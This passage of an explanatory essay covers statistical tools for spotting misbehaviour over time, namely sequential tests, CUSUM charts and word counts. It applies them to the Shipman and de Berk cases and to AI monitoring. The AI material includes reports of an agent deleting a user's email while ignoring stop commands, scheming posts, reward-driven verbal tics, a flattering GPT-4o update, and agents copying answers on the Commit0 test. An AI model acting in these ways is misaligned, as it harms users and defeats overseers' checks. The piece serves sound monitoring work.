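which is about 0.04 for a true correlation of 0.1, 0.34 for 0.6 and 0.72 for 0.9. The middle value is very close to the average rating of 33 out of 100 that Well and colleagues' students gave to a correlation of 0.6 after looking at pairs of numbers. Plotting the pairs may make them quicker to read without making a weak relationship look much stronger.

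Other charts probably won't solve the problem. In 2014 Lane Harrison and colleagues found that laws of the same form describe how well people judge correlation in several other common charts, and that scatterplots were among the best for this.

### A display for yes/no misbehaviour

Scatterplots are particularly unsuitable for yes/no data. All 1,000 invented transcripts would fall on four points, one for each cell of the contingency table. Moving the dots slightly to avoid overlap would produce four clouds of 10, 190, 10 and 790 dots, and the largest would contain the least informative transcripts.

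Two rates side by side show the relationship much better:

| Prompt | False claims | Transcripts | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a deadline | 10 | 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| No deadline | 10 | 800 | 1.25% | 0.7% to 2.3% |

Readers can see at once that the first rate is four times the second and that the two intervals don't overlap. Each row includes the number of transcripts, the kind of information that Hsee and Li's participants overlooked. The rates are already calculated, so readers don't have to do the step that most of Shaklee and Tucker's students got wrong. A bar chart of the two rates would also work if its axis ended near 10%, but both bars would be almost invisible on an axis from zero to 100%.

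It is probably best to look at the table first, then read transcripts to check the labels and look for an explanation. The transcripts must be labelled before there can be a table, but a different person or an AI judge can do that. A table also shows only the comparison chosen for its rows, so finding a pattern nobody has named requires other tools, such as maps that place agents with similar behaviour close together.

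Combining unlike cases in one table can also create a false pattern. Suppose 100 of the 200 deadline prompts and 100 of the 800 others asked for hard tasks, and all 20 false claims came from hard tasks, ten from each group. The rate of false claims would then be 10% for hard tasks and zero for easy ones, with or without a deadline. The table above would still show 5% with a deadline and 1.25% without, although deadlines made no difference. Separate rows for hard and easy tasks would reveal this, as long as someone had recorded how hard each task was.

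## Deaths counted over time: Harold Shipman and Lucia de Berk

The salary experiments compared groups at a single moment. When cases arrive one after another, someone also has to decide when there are enough of them to act on. Health services and courts have sometimes acted too late and sometimes on too little evidence. The English doctor Harold Shipman killed patients for more than 20 years before the police arrested him, and a Dutch court mistook a run of deaths for murder and sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison.

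### Deaths that looked normal one at a time

Shipman was a general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, and most of his victims were older women. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes the death of an 81-year-old woman whom Shipman had arranged to visit at home in January 1986 because she had a bad chest. Relatives found her dead on the sofa. Sixteen years later, a public inquiry concluded that he must have killed her, almost certainly with an injection of diamorphine. The inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, and she was the 65th.

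Few people are surprised when an 81-year-old with a chest complaint dies in winter. Shipman also altered medical records to make healthy patients look as if they had been ill, according to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society. A colleague who read one of those records would have thought the death plausible. Other doctors eventually noticed that an unusual number of his patients were dying, but the police investigated in 1998 and found too little evidence to charge him. They arrested him later that year, after learning of suspicious changes to patients' wills that left him their assets.

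The pattern became obvious once the deaths were counted. In 2001 Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed, for people who died at home or in his practice, with the number expected based on other local GPs. Among patients aged 65 and over, Shipman had signed about 175 more than expected for women and 49 more for men. This excess almost exactly matched the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry confirmed a year later. Plots in Spiegelhalter (2019), *Learning from Data*, also show that deaths among Shipman's patients were concentrated at certain times of day, unlike those among other GPs' patients, a pattern that no single death could reveal.

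### A running sum of evidence

Baker had the benefit of hindsight, but while the deaths are still happening, a single bad year is weak evidence. Thomas (2003) reports in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* that in the early 1990s Shipman had about ten more deaths a year than expected, which put him about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Among 1,000 ordinary doctors, about 45 would have an excess at least that large in any one year by chance. Only one or two would average an excess that large over three years, so it helps to add up the evidence as it arrives.

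Statisticians developed methods for doing this during the Second World War to check the output of arms factories. In the sequential probability ratio test, described in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004), after each new case the tester decides that the rate is normal, decides that it has risen, or waits for another case.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 transcripts normally contains a certain kind of misbehaviour, and a company wants to know as soon as possible if the rate doubles to 2 in 1,000. Each transcript's likelihood ratio here compares the doubled rate with the normal one. Taking logarithms lets the tester add these ratios instead of multiplying them:

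bad transcript: ln(0.002 / 0.001) = +0.693

clean transcript: ln(0.998 / 0.999) = −0.0010

The running sum jumps at each bad transcript and falls very slowly between them. It takes about 692 clean transcripts to cancel the jump from one bad one.

The tester stops when the sum reaches one of two thresholds. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of missing a real doubling, these are

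upper threshold = ln[(1 − β) / α]

lower threshold = ln[β / (1 − α)]

With both chances at 1%, the thresholds are ln 99 and −ln 99, or about 4.6 and −4.6. This is because every series of transcripts that ends at the upper threshold is at least 99 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the normal one. The test is meant to catch 99% of doublings, so these series have a combined probability of 99% if the rate has doubled, and therefore at most 1% if it hasn't.

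The expected wait depends on the average step. At the doubled rate, the average step is 0.002 × 0.693 − 0.998 × 0.0010, or about 0.00039 per transcript, so the sum reaches 4.6 after about 12,000 transcripts on average. A test with the same error rates and a sample size fixed in advance would require just over 30,000. If the rate is still normal, the sum reaches the lower threshold after about 15,000 transcripts.

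In continuous monitoring, this test may be slow to detect a doubling of the rate after a long good period, because the sum may have fallen far below the upper threshold. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero. It has only an upper threshold, so the tester never concludes for good that all is well. The table shows how the threshold affects the chart in this example. The last column assumes that the sum is at zero when the rate doubles.

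| Threshold | Average number of transcripts between false alarms | Average number of transcripts from doubling to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 590,000 | 11,000 |
| 7 | 4.5 million | 16,000 |
| 9 | 33 million | 21,000 |

Raising the threshold by two points delays a true alarm by about 5,000 transcripts and makes false alarms seven to nine times rarer. A person who reads 50 transcripts a week would take more than four years to read 11,000, which a company with 50 million transcripts a week produces in about two minutes.

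An AI judge could label the transcripts, but its errors would make an increase in bad ones harder to detect. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of clean transcripts as bad, a doubling of the true rate raises the observed rate only from about 1.1% to 1.2%. The two-threshold test would then need roughly 100,000 transcripts instead of 12,000.

The company must also know the normal rate. In this example, the sum tends to rise whenever the true rate is above about 1.44 in 1,000. An agent with a steady rate of 1.5 in 1,000, perhaps because it gets harder tasks, would set off the alarm repeatedly even though nothing had changed.

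### The other doctors who set off the alarm

Spiegelhalter applied the two-threshold test to Shipman's patients, with acceptable error rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Among older women, the test would have raised an alarm in 1985, after only 40 deaths. Shipman was arrested 13 years later, and at least 150 of his victims died in that time. However, Spiegelhalter and Best point out that this was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on individual GPs' death rates at the time.

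Testing a chart on Shipman alone can't show how many innocent doctors would look just as suspicious. For the inquiry, Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 GPs, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. They adjusted for patients' ages and allowed for unmeasured differences between practices. *Following Shipman* (2003) reports that 33 GPs, including Shipman, crossed a threshold designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations, and 12 crossed one designed to detect a rise of four. England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs, so at the same rates the two charts would have flagged roughly 880 and 320 of them.

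Five of the other 11 GPs who crossed the stricter threshold worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) reports that their death rates were 45% to 139% above the local average for patients of the same age and sex. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care. The most likely explanation was that the five looked after many nursing-home residents. Their death rates correlated at 0.95 with the share of deaths in nursing homes.

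The alarms were correct in that these doctors' patients did have a higher death rate than the charts' baseline, but that baseline was too low for their patients. Billett and colleagues add that a nursing-home effect isn't entirely reassuring, because care in such homes can be poor. Similarly, if an agent made more false claims because customers gave it harder tasks, that would explain an alarm, but the customers would still be getting more false claims.

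Reading the individual cases was slow and expensive, and for 39 of the 153 patients, neither reviewer could tell from the notes whether they would have signed the death certificate. These deaths looked more suspicious than the rest until the investigators found that the notes for them were simply worse. The reviewers also knew which doctors were under investigation. They cleared those doctors, but such knowledge can make reviewers more likely to find fault.

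### One in 342 million

Lucia de Berk worked at a children's hospital in The Hague, where staff had gossiped about her difficult past and striking personality. When a child in her care died suddenly in 2001, the hospital looked for other deaths and resuscitations during her shifts. Investigators then did the same at another hospital where she had worked. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, give the figures that reached the court:

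| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Second hospital, ward 41 | 336 | 1 (later corrected to 3) | 5 | 1 |
| Second hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |

At the prosecutor's request, Henk Elffers calculated the probability that at least this many incidents would fall in de Berk's shifts if they were scattered over all shifts at random. For the children's hospital, it was about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, because any of the 27 nurses there might have attracted suspicion, then multiplied together the results for the three wards. This gave less than 1 in 342 million. In 2003 a court convicted de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders, and an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven. The appeal court claimed to have set the calculation aside, but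 Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) argue in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* that its verdict still relied on the intuition that so many incidents were very improbable. She was acquitted after a retrial in 2010.

The counts themselves were unsound. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been present. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) adds that investigators counted events in her shifts and discarded others in her colleagues' shifts. De Berk worked 14% of the shifts at the children's hospital, so if 58 doubtful events had been spread evenly over all shifts, about eight would have fallen in hers. In the extreme case, investigators who counted those eight and dropped the other 50 would have produced the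 first row of the table even if she had done nothing.

Elffers also tested the suspicion on the data that had caused it. The eight incidents at the children's hospital had raised the suspicion about de Berk, so they couldn't serve as independent evidence against her. He used a factor of 27 to correct for this, but Meester and colleagues object that the choice was arbitrary. A strange run of incidents could have happened to any nurse in the country. Correcting for 100,000 nurses instead of 27 changes the 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 90. Meester and colleagues prefer to use only the data from the second hospital. They get a p-value of 0.0038 if they pool its wards and 0.022 if they allow for the wards' different incident rates.

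Multiplying the three p-values was a mistake. Ten ordinary wards, each with a p-value of 0.5, would give a product of about 1 in 1,000. A standard correction by the statistician Ronald Fisher accounts for the number of p-values multiplied, and changes 1 in 342 million to about 1 in 1.6 million.

Accounting for innocent differences between nurses changes the result even more. In one hospital that Green and colleagues describe, most deaths happened in the morning, when full-time nurses worked most of their hours. A conscientious nurse also notices deaths sooner, so they are more likely to be recorded during her shift than during the next one. When Gill and colleagues allowed for such differences, the chance of a nurse experiencing as many incidents as de Berk rose to about 1 in 49.

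Even a correct p-value would only have measured how often innocent nurses have a run of incidents like de Berk's. The court needed the probability that a nurse with such a run is innocent, and it confused the two when it called it "extremely improbable" that she had experienced the incidents by coincidence. These probabilities differ greatly because murderous nurses are so rare. If one nurse in 10 million is a killer, and a certain run of deaths is a million times as likely with a killer as without one, the odds are still ten to one that a nurse with such a run is innocent.

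The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to calculate the probability that de Berk was guilty. He started with odds of 1 in 100,000 that she was a murderer and multiplied them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence: 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for toxic substances found in two patients, 5 for a diary entry about a "compulsion", and a half because she had never confessed. This gave odds of 8.75 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 90%. Meester and colleagues think that such numbers can hardly be justified. Still, they show how much depended on the incidents, because without the factor of 7,000 the odds of guilt fall to about 1 in 800.

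### Safeguards for an investigation

Most of the safeguards in this table come from Green and colleagues. The second follows from how Meester and colleagues reanalysed the data. The last column shows how each might apply to AI transcripts.

| What went wrong | Safeguard | Equivalent for transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts called incidents suspicious because de Berk was present | Experts judge each death before learning who was on duty | The labeller doesn't know the date, the model version or the suspected trigger |
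| The same data raised the suspicion and tested it | Test the suspicion on other data | Test a suspected pattern on new transcripts |
| Investigators considered only murder and chance | Independent experts list other causes, and statisticians compare similar shifts | List changes in users, tasks and logging, and compare similar tasks |
| The court treated a small p-value as strong proof | Weigh it against the rarity of the crime and look for direct evidence | Treat an alarm as a reason to check logs and files |

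A company can give the same tasks to a model again, or to the previous version, and make a new count, whereas a hospital can't repeat a year with a different nurse on duty. The second safeguard is therefore easy to apply to any behaviour common enough to reappear.

The third is harder, because people may not think of the real cause. Green and colleagues describe a neonatal ward in England where a rise in deaths raised suspicion. A medical statistician worked out the date the death rate had risen, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the ward began using milk formula from a new supplier. A company that kept a dated list of every change to its models, prompts and monitors could make the same kind of check whenever a chart triggered an alarm.

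The two cases differ in their direct evidence. Investigators who followed up the statistics on Shipman found forged records and lethal doses of drugs. Those who investigated de Berk found an ambiguous diary entry and weak toxicological evidence. Green and colleagues argue that if a careful, open-minded investigation finds nothing to support a statistical alarm, this may be good evidence of innocence.

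### Reports of scheming on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) counted AI misbehaviour over time using material people had shared online. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.

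A cheap language model discarded 95% of the posts as irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. It scored 895 of them 5 or higher, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents. The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts transcripts, but a post may show only a screenshot of part of a session.

Some of these incidents need no statistics. In one, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. If the report is genuine, it proves that such a thing can happen outside a laboratory. The trend is harder to interpret:

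| Monthly count | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Sessions with AI models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Chance can't explain a rise from 65 to 319. Incidents per 1,000 filtered posts also nearly tripled, from 2.1 to 6.0. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5, designed to detect a doubling from 2.1, would raise an alarm after about 5,000 posts on average, less than a week's worth. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report a p-value below one in a billion for the trend after allowing for the growth in posts. When they also allowed for incidents varying more from day to day than chance alone would produce, the p-value rose to 0.006, which is still significant but much weaker evidence. De Berk's figure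 of 1 in 342 million also became far less extreme once statisticians allowed for ordinary differences between nurses.

Neither p-value is the probability that the models' behaviour stayed the same. The number of incidents is the product of four things: how many sessions people run, how often a model misbehaves in a session, how often users post about it with good evidence, and how often the search and the scoring catch the post. If the number of sessions doubled, users became 1.75 times as likely to post good evidence, and the search and scoring caught 1.4 times as large a share of those posts, the number of incidents would be 4.9 times as high with no change in the models' behaviour.

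Dividing by the number of posts corrects only for influences that affect incidents and other posts equally, such as a general increase in talk about AI. It can't correct for a shift from chatbots to agents, which have more opportunities to delete files and more users who post screenshots of their work. Several popular agents came out during those months. The rate of 698 out of 183,420, or 0.4%, also doesn't measure how often AI models scheme, because people chose to post these sessions and a search picked them out for signs of trouble.

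The scoring avoided one of the errors in de Berk's case, since one model applied the same written rules to posts from every month. In a check on 52 posts, the model agreed with two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. The scale mostly measures how well a post documents the behaviour, so if users began to attach clearer screenshots, many posts would move from 4 to 5 without any change in the AI systems' behaviour.

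Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible explanations, and say that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require the number of sessions in which it could have schemed but didn't. AI companies have records of those sessions, but the researchers could also learn something from their own data, because their scoring model marked posts that showed only mundane errors, which people share in much the same way. If well-documented posts about mundane agent errors also rose nearly fivefold, wider use and more posting would probably explain the trend. If they rose only 1.7 times, a change in the models' behaviour would become much more likely.

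## Creature words and flattery in ChatGPT

The researchers who counted posts on X didn't know how many sessions the posts came from. OpenAI has session records for ChatGPT, and twice within a year its staff had a vague feeling that something was wrong with a model. In one case, they counted words and traced the model's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in training. In the other, some testers felt that an update was slightly off, but the measurements looked good and OpenAI released the update, which flattered users.

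### One researcher's hunch

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI therefore looked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's metaphors asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

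Nobody could have measured that rise by reading responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 contained "goblin" before the launch and 2.75 in 10,000 did afterwards. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 96,000 responses from each period, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. The researcher had seen only a few goblins, but a goblin in a metaphor is memorable enough to suggest counting the word. Those few could also have come from a model that had always used the word just as often.

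OpenAI decided the prevalence was not especially alarming. That was reasonable if the question was how many users would be bothered. But the rate had nearly tripled in one release, which suggested that something in training was raising it and might continue to.

### Two thirds of the mentions in 2.5% of the responses

With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures. This time OpenAI split the count by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's tone. The Nerdy personality used a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

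The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so its responses contained the word about 27 times as often as the average response. The other personalities produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, which is about a third of the average rate. The word was therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

Even so, the correlation might be small. If one response in 1,000 contained the word, and none contained it twice, phi would be only 0.13, slightly higher than for deadlines and false claims in the invented transcripts. But a reviewer could have found the link from very few examples. Of ten mentions, about seven would come from Nerdy. If the setting made no difference, the chance of seven or more coming from Nerdy would be less than one in a billion. The reviewer would only need to see the setting next to each response and know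 that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of traffic.

The split also showed where the habit was growing. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* reproduces OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 40 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Professional and Efficient | Little change or a slight fall | About 1 |

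OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the split alone couldn't prove the model was responsible, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. To rule that out, OpenAI had to compare answers to the same tasks.

### The reward behind the habit

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers to a task, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

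The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the words had no effect on the reward, 16 or more out of 21 would favour the creatures about once in 75 tries. The same percentage from more datasets would be even less likely to arise by chance.

The reward may have favoured playful answers, some of which happened to contain goblins, rather than the words themselves. OpenAI describes the process in roughly this way, and the comparison doesn't rule it out. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again would separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly mattered for the repair, since this reward was making goblins more common either way.

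OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in other personalities, because it had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt, so the habit had apparently spread from one setting to the others. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which could reinforce the habit. As the table shows, the habit spread much less evenly in actual use, perhaps because the Professional and Efficient settings discourage metaphors.

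OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model's training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction, which appeared twice, was not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". If OpenAI had split its November count by personality, it might have found the cause in time for GPT-5.5.

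People and counts contributed different things at each stage:

| Stage | What people contributed | What counting contributed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Complaints about tone, and two words to check | The size of the rise |
| GPT-5.4 | The impression that creatures were multiplying | The link with the Nerdy personality |
| Search for the cause | The suspicion that personality training was involved | The reward that favoured creature words |
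| Search of GPT-5.5's training data | The judgement that most frogs were legitimate | Other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons |

In this case people supplied the suspicions and counting tested them. OpenAI published the story of a hunch that proved correct, so the case doesn't show that staff hunches are usually good. The November check covered other verbal tics too, and the value of hunches depends on how many of those were false alarms.

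### Counting every word

OpenAI counted "goblin" because someone suggested it. A company could also count every word and see which have become more common than expected. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) did this for 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. Its method was adapted from excess mortality, which compares deaths during an epidemic with the number expected from earlier years.

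For each of 26,657 words, they found the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, before many researchers wrote with ChatGPT, and extended the trend in a straight line to 2024. Dividing the real 2024 share by this expected share picks out rare words, such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected, while subtracting the expected share picks out common words, such as "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. Readers noticed "delve" and joked about it, but an extra "potential" in one abstract out of 20 attracts no attention. "Goblin" also had a high ratio, which helps explain why a person spotted it.

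With so many words, some will jump in frequency in any year. Kobak and colleagues therefore set their thresholds so that most words in the years before the COVID pandemic fell well below them. In 2024, 454 words exceeded the thresholds, compared with 190 in 2021, when the pandemic made words like "coronavirus" common in abstracts. Nearly all the excess words of 2024 were stylistic. By combining them, they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

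Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the estimate. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The gap of 17 points understates the use of AI, because some authors who used it would have written "these" anyway. Only the other 67% of abstracts could gain the word from AI, so the share written with its help is at least 17/67, or 25%. In general,

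share written with AI ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

This minimum is close to the true share if nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one word from the chosen set. Using large sets of words and the full text of papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI help. The estimate assumes that the straight line is still a good guide three years after ChatGPT's release. People may have started using words typical of AI writing, or avoiding them.

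A company comparing two of its own models doesn't need to extend a trend line, because it can give both models the same prompts. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found overused words in a similar way, by comparing 9,953 AI-written abstracts with 10,000 human ones. The company could also check every word. With a Bonferroni correction for 25,000 words, finding the hypothetical rise in "goblin" would take about 380,000 responses from each model instead of 96,000, but a program could easily count the words in that many.

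Deciding which changes matter is harder, since a new model may use thousands of words more or less often than the old one. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a tic as a recurrent expression with only a weak connection to what the text needs to communicate. They recommend counting how many responses contain the expression, then having people judge how many of those uses were unwarranted. Based on the count alone, "frog" might look like the same kind of tic as "goblin", but most uses of "frog" were warranted.

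A fixed list of suspicious words also goes out of date. In abstracts from the publisher MDPI, "delve" fell from 0.3% in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025, while "underscore" rose from 1.6% to 2.5%, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). If OpenAI had tracked only "goblin", it could have missed a model that switched to "raccoon".

Word counts are much less useful for detecting flattery. An answer can praise a terrible plan in ordinary words, and a phrase like "great question" is sometimes deserved. Wu and colleagues say that someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

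### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

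OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

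OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, but the testers' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI describes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too quick to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

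The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because people often like being flattered. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with 2,405 people. Advice that took the participants' side made them less willing to repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge the A/B test. If flattery raised the ratings in training, it would raise them in the test as well, and a larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

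The change in this episode was probably common or obvious, since testers noticed it in a limited number of conversations each and users noticed it within days. The episode therefore doesn't show that people can detect weak signals. The testers did better than the metrics because none of the metrics measured flattery.

The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that odd models are common in development, and that OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against something like a hundred or more other signals. To judge how much weight such a warning deserves, a company needs the testers' past record, including their false alarms. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers object to 90% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. An update they object to would then have a 25% chance of being bad. That may not justify cancelling a launch, but it would justify a few days' delay to find a way to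 measure what the testers objected to.

OpenAI promised to make that kind of delay possible. It said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models early
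- improve its fixed tests and A/B tests
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that, in early tests on real traffic, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users than the latest GPT-4o.

### Tests for a shift in behaviour

Once a company can score flattery, it can test whether a new model flatters more than the old one. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a sequential test that adds up evidence as it arrives, like the charts for Shipman's patients. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on how the scores will differ. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever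 reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The test reports a change when the gambler reaches $20, so its false alarm rate is at most 5%, however often someone checks the result.

Suppose the old model flatters in 10% of its answers and the new one in 20%. The gambler's money grows by 40% whenever only the new model flatters, shrinks by 40% whenever only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. On average, the gambler would reach $20 after about 150 prompts. In the real test, a small neural network learns from earlier answers how to bet, so nobody has to specify in advance what the change will look like. The company can also set a tolerance so that small differences don't trigger an alarm.

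Richter and colleagues used a program that scores text for toxicity to try the test on models whose safety training they had deliberately weakened. The test detected even the least altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. The researchers warn that it isn't designed for changes confined to a few unusual prompts, and that it requires a way to score the behaviour. OpenAI's release process had no such score for flattery in April 2025. A test for mentions of goblins would have missed most of them if none of its prompts used the Nerdy setting.

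Outsiders can run simpler checks to learn whether a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services that give software access to models, run for more than four months. It concludes that undisclosed changes are widespread. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents a similar monitor, which accumulates evidence much as the gambler accumulates winnings. Such checks can show when a service changed, but not whether it became more flattering.

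To compare two models, a reviewer also needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this by asking each model every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about three percentage points in a model that nearly always behaved well. For models that behaved less consistently, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points.

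In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that after harmful training, some of seven kinds of behaviour changed but their average did not. Whether the model reasoned before answering mattered even more. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and tested whether it would seek more resources or power than its tasks required. With reasoning on, its share of good answers was only 1.2 points lower than that of a version trained on correct advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With reasoning off, its share was 30 points lower.

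## Copied answers in Commit0, found by comparing groups of agents

OpenAI's staff had to suspect a habit of mentioning goblins before they could count the mentions. Counting every word can uncover an unsuspected verbal habit, but it can miss a repeated action, because agents can do the same thing with quite different commands. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody yet suspects. It maps everything that several groups of AI agents did and marks the places where one group stands out. A person then decides whether the actions there are misbehaviour. The researchers used it to find a flaw in Commit0, a coding test in which some agents had been copying the answers.

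### From transcripts to a map

Hodoscope first splits each transcript into actions, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file from the Django project becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by a likely reason. The summaries leave out names like Django because the map would otherwise group actions by project instead of by behaviour.

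A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard method called t-SNE then reduces each list to two numbers, which give the action's position on a flat map. It is designed to keep close neighbours together, so similar actions form clusters.

Next comes the comparison. A group might be all the runs by one model, or all the runs under one condition. For each group, Hodoscope estimates the density at every point on the map, meaning the share of the group's actions that fall near that point, per unit of area. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups. With K groups, the gap for group g at point p is

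Δ(p) = density of g at p − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1)

Here is an invented example with three models:

| Place on the map | Density, model A | Density, model B | Density, model C | Gap for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
| Editing a file | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.25 − 0.32 = −0.07 |
| Reading old versions of the code | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.15 |

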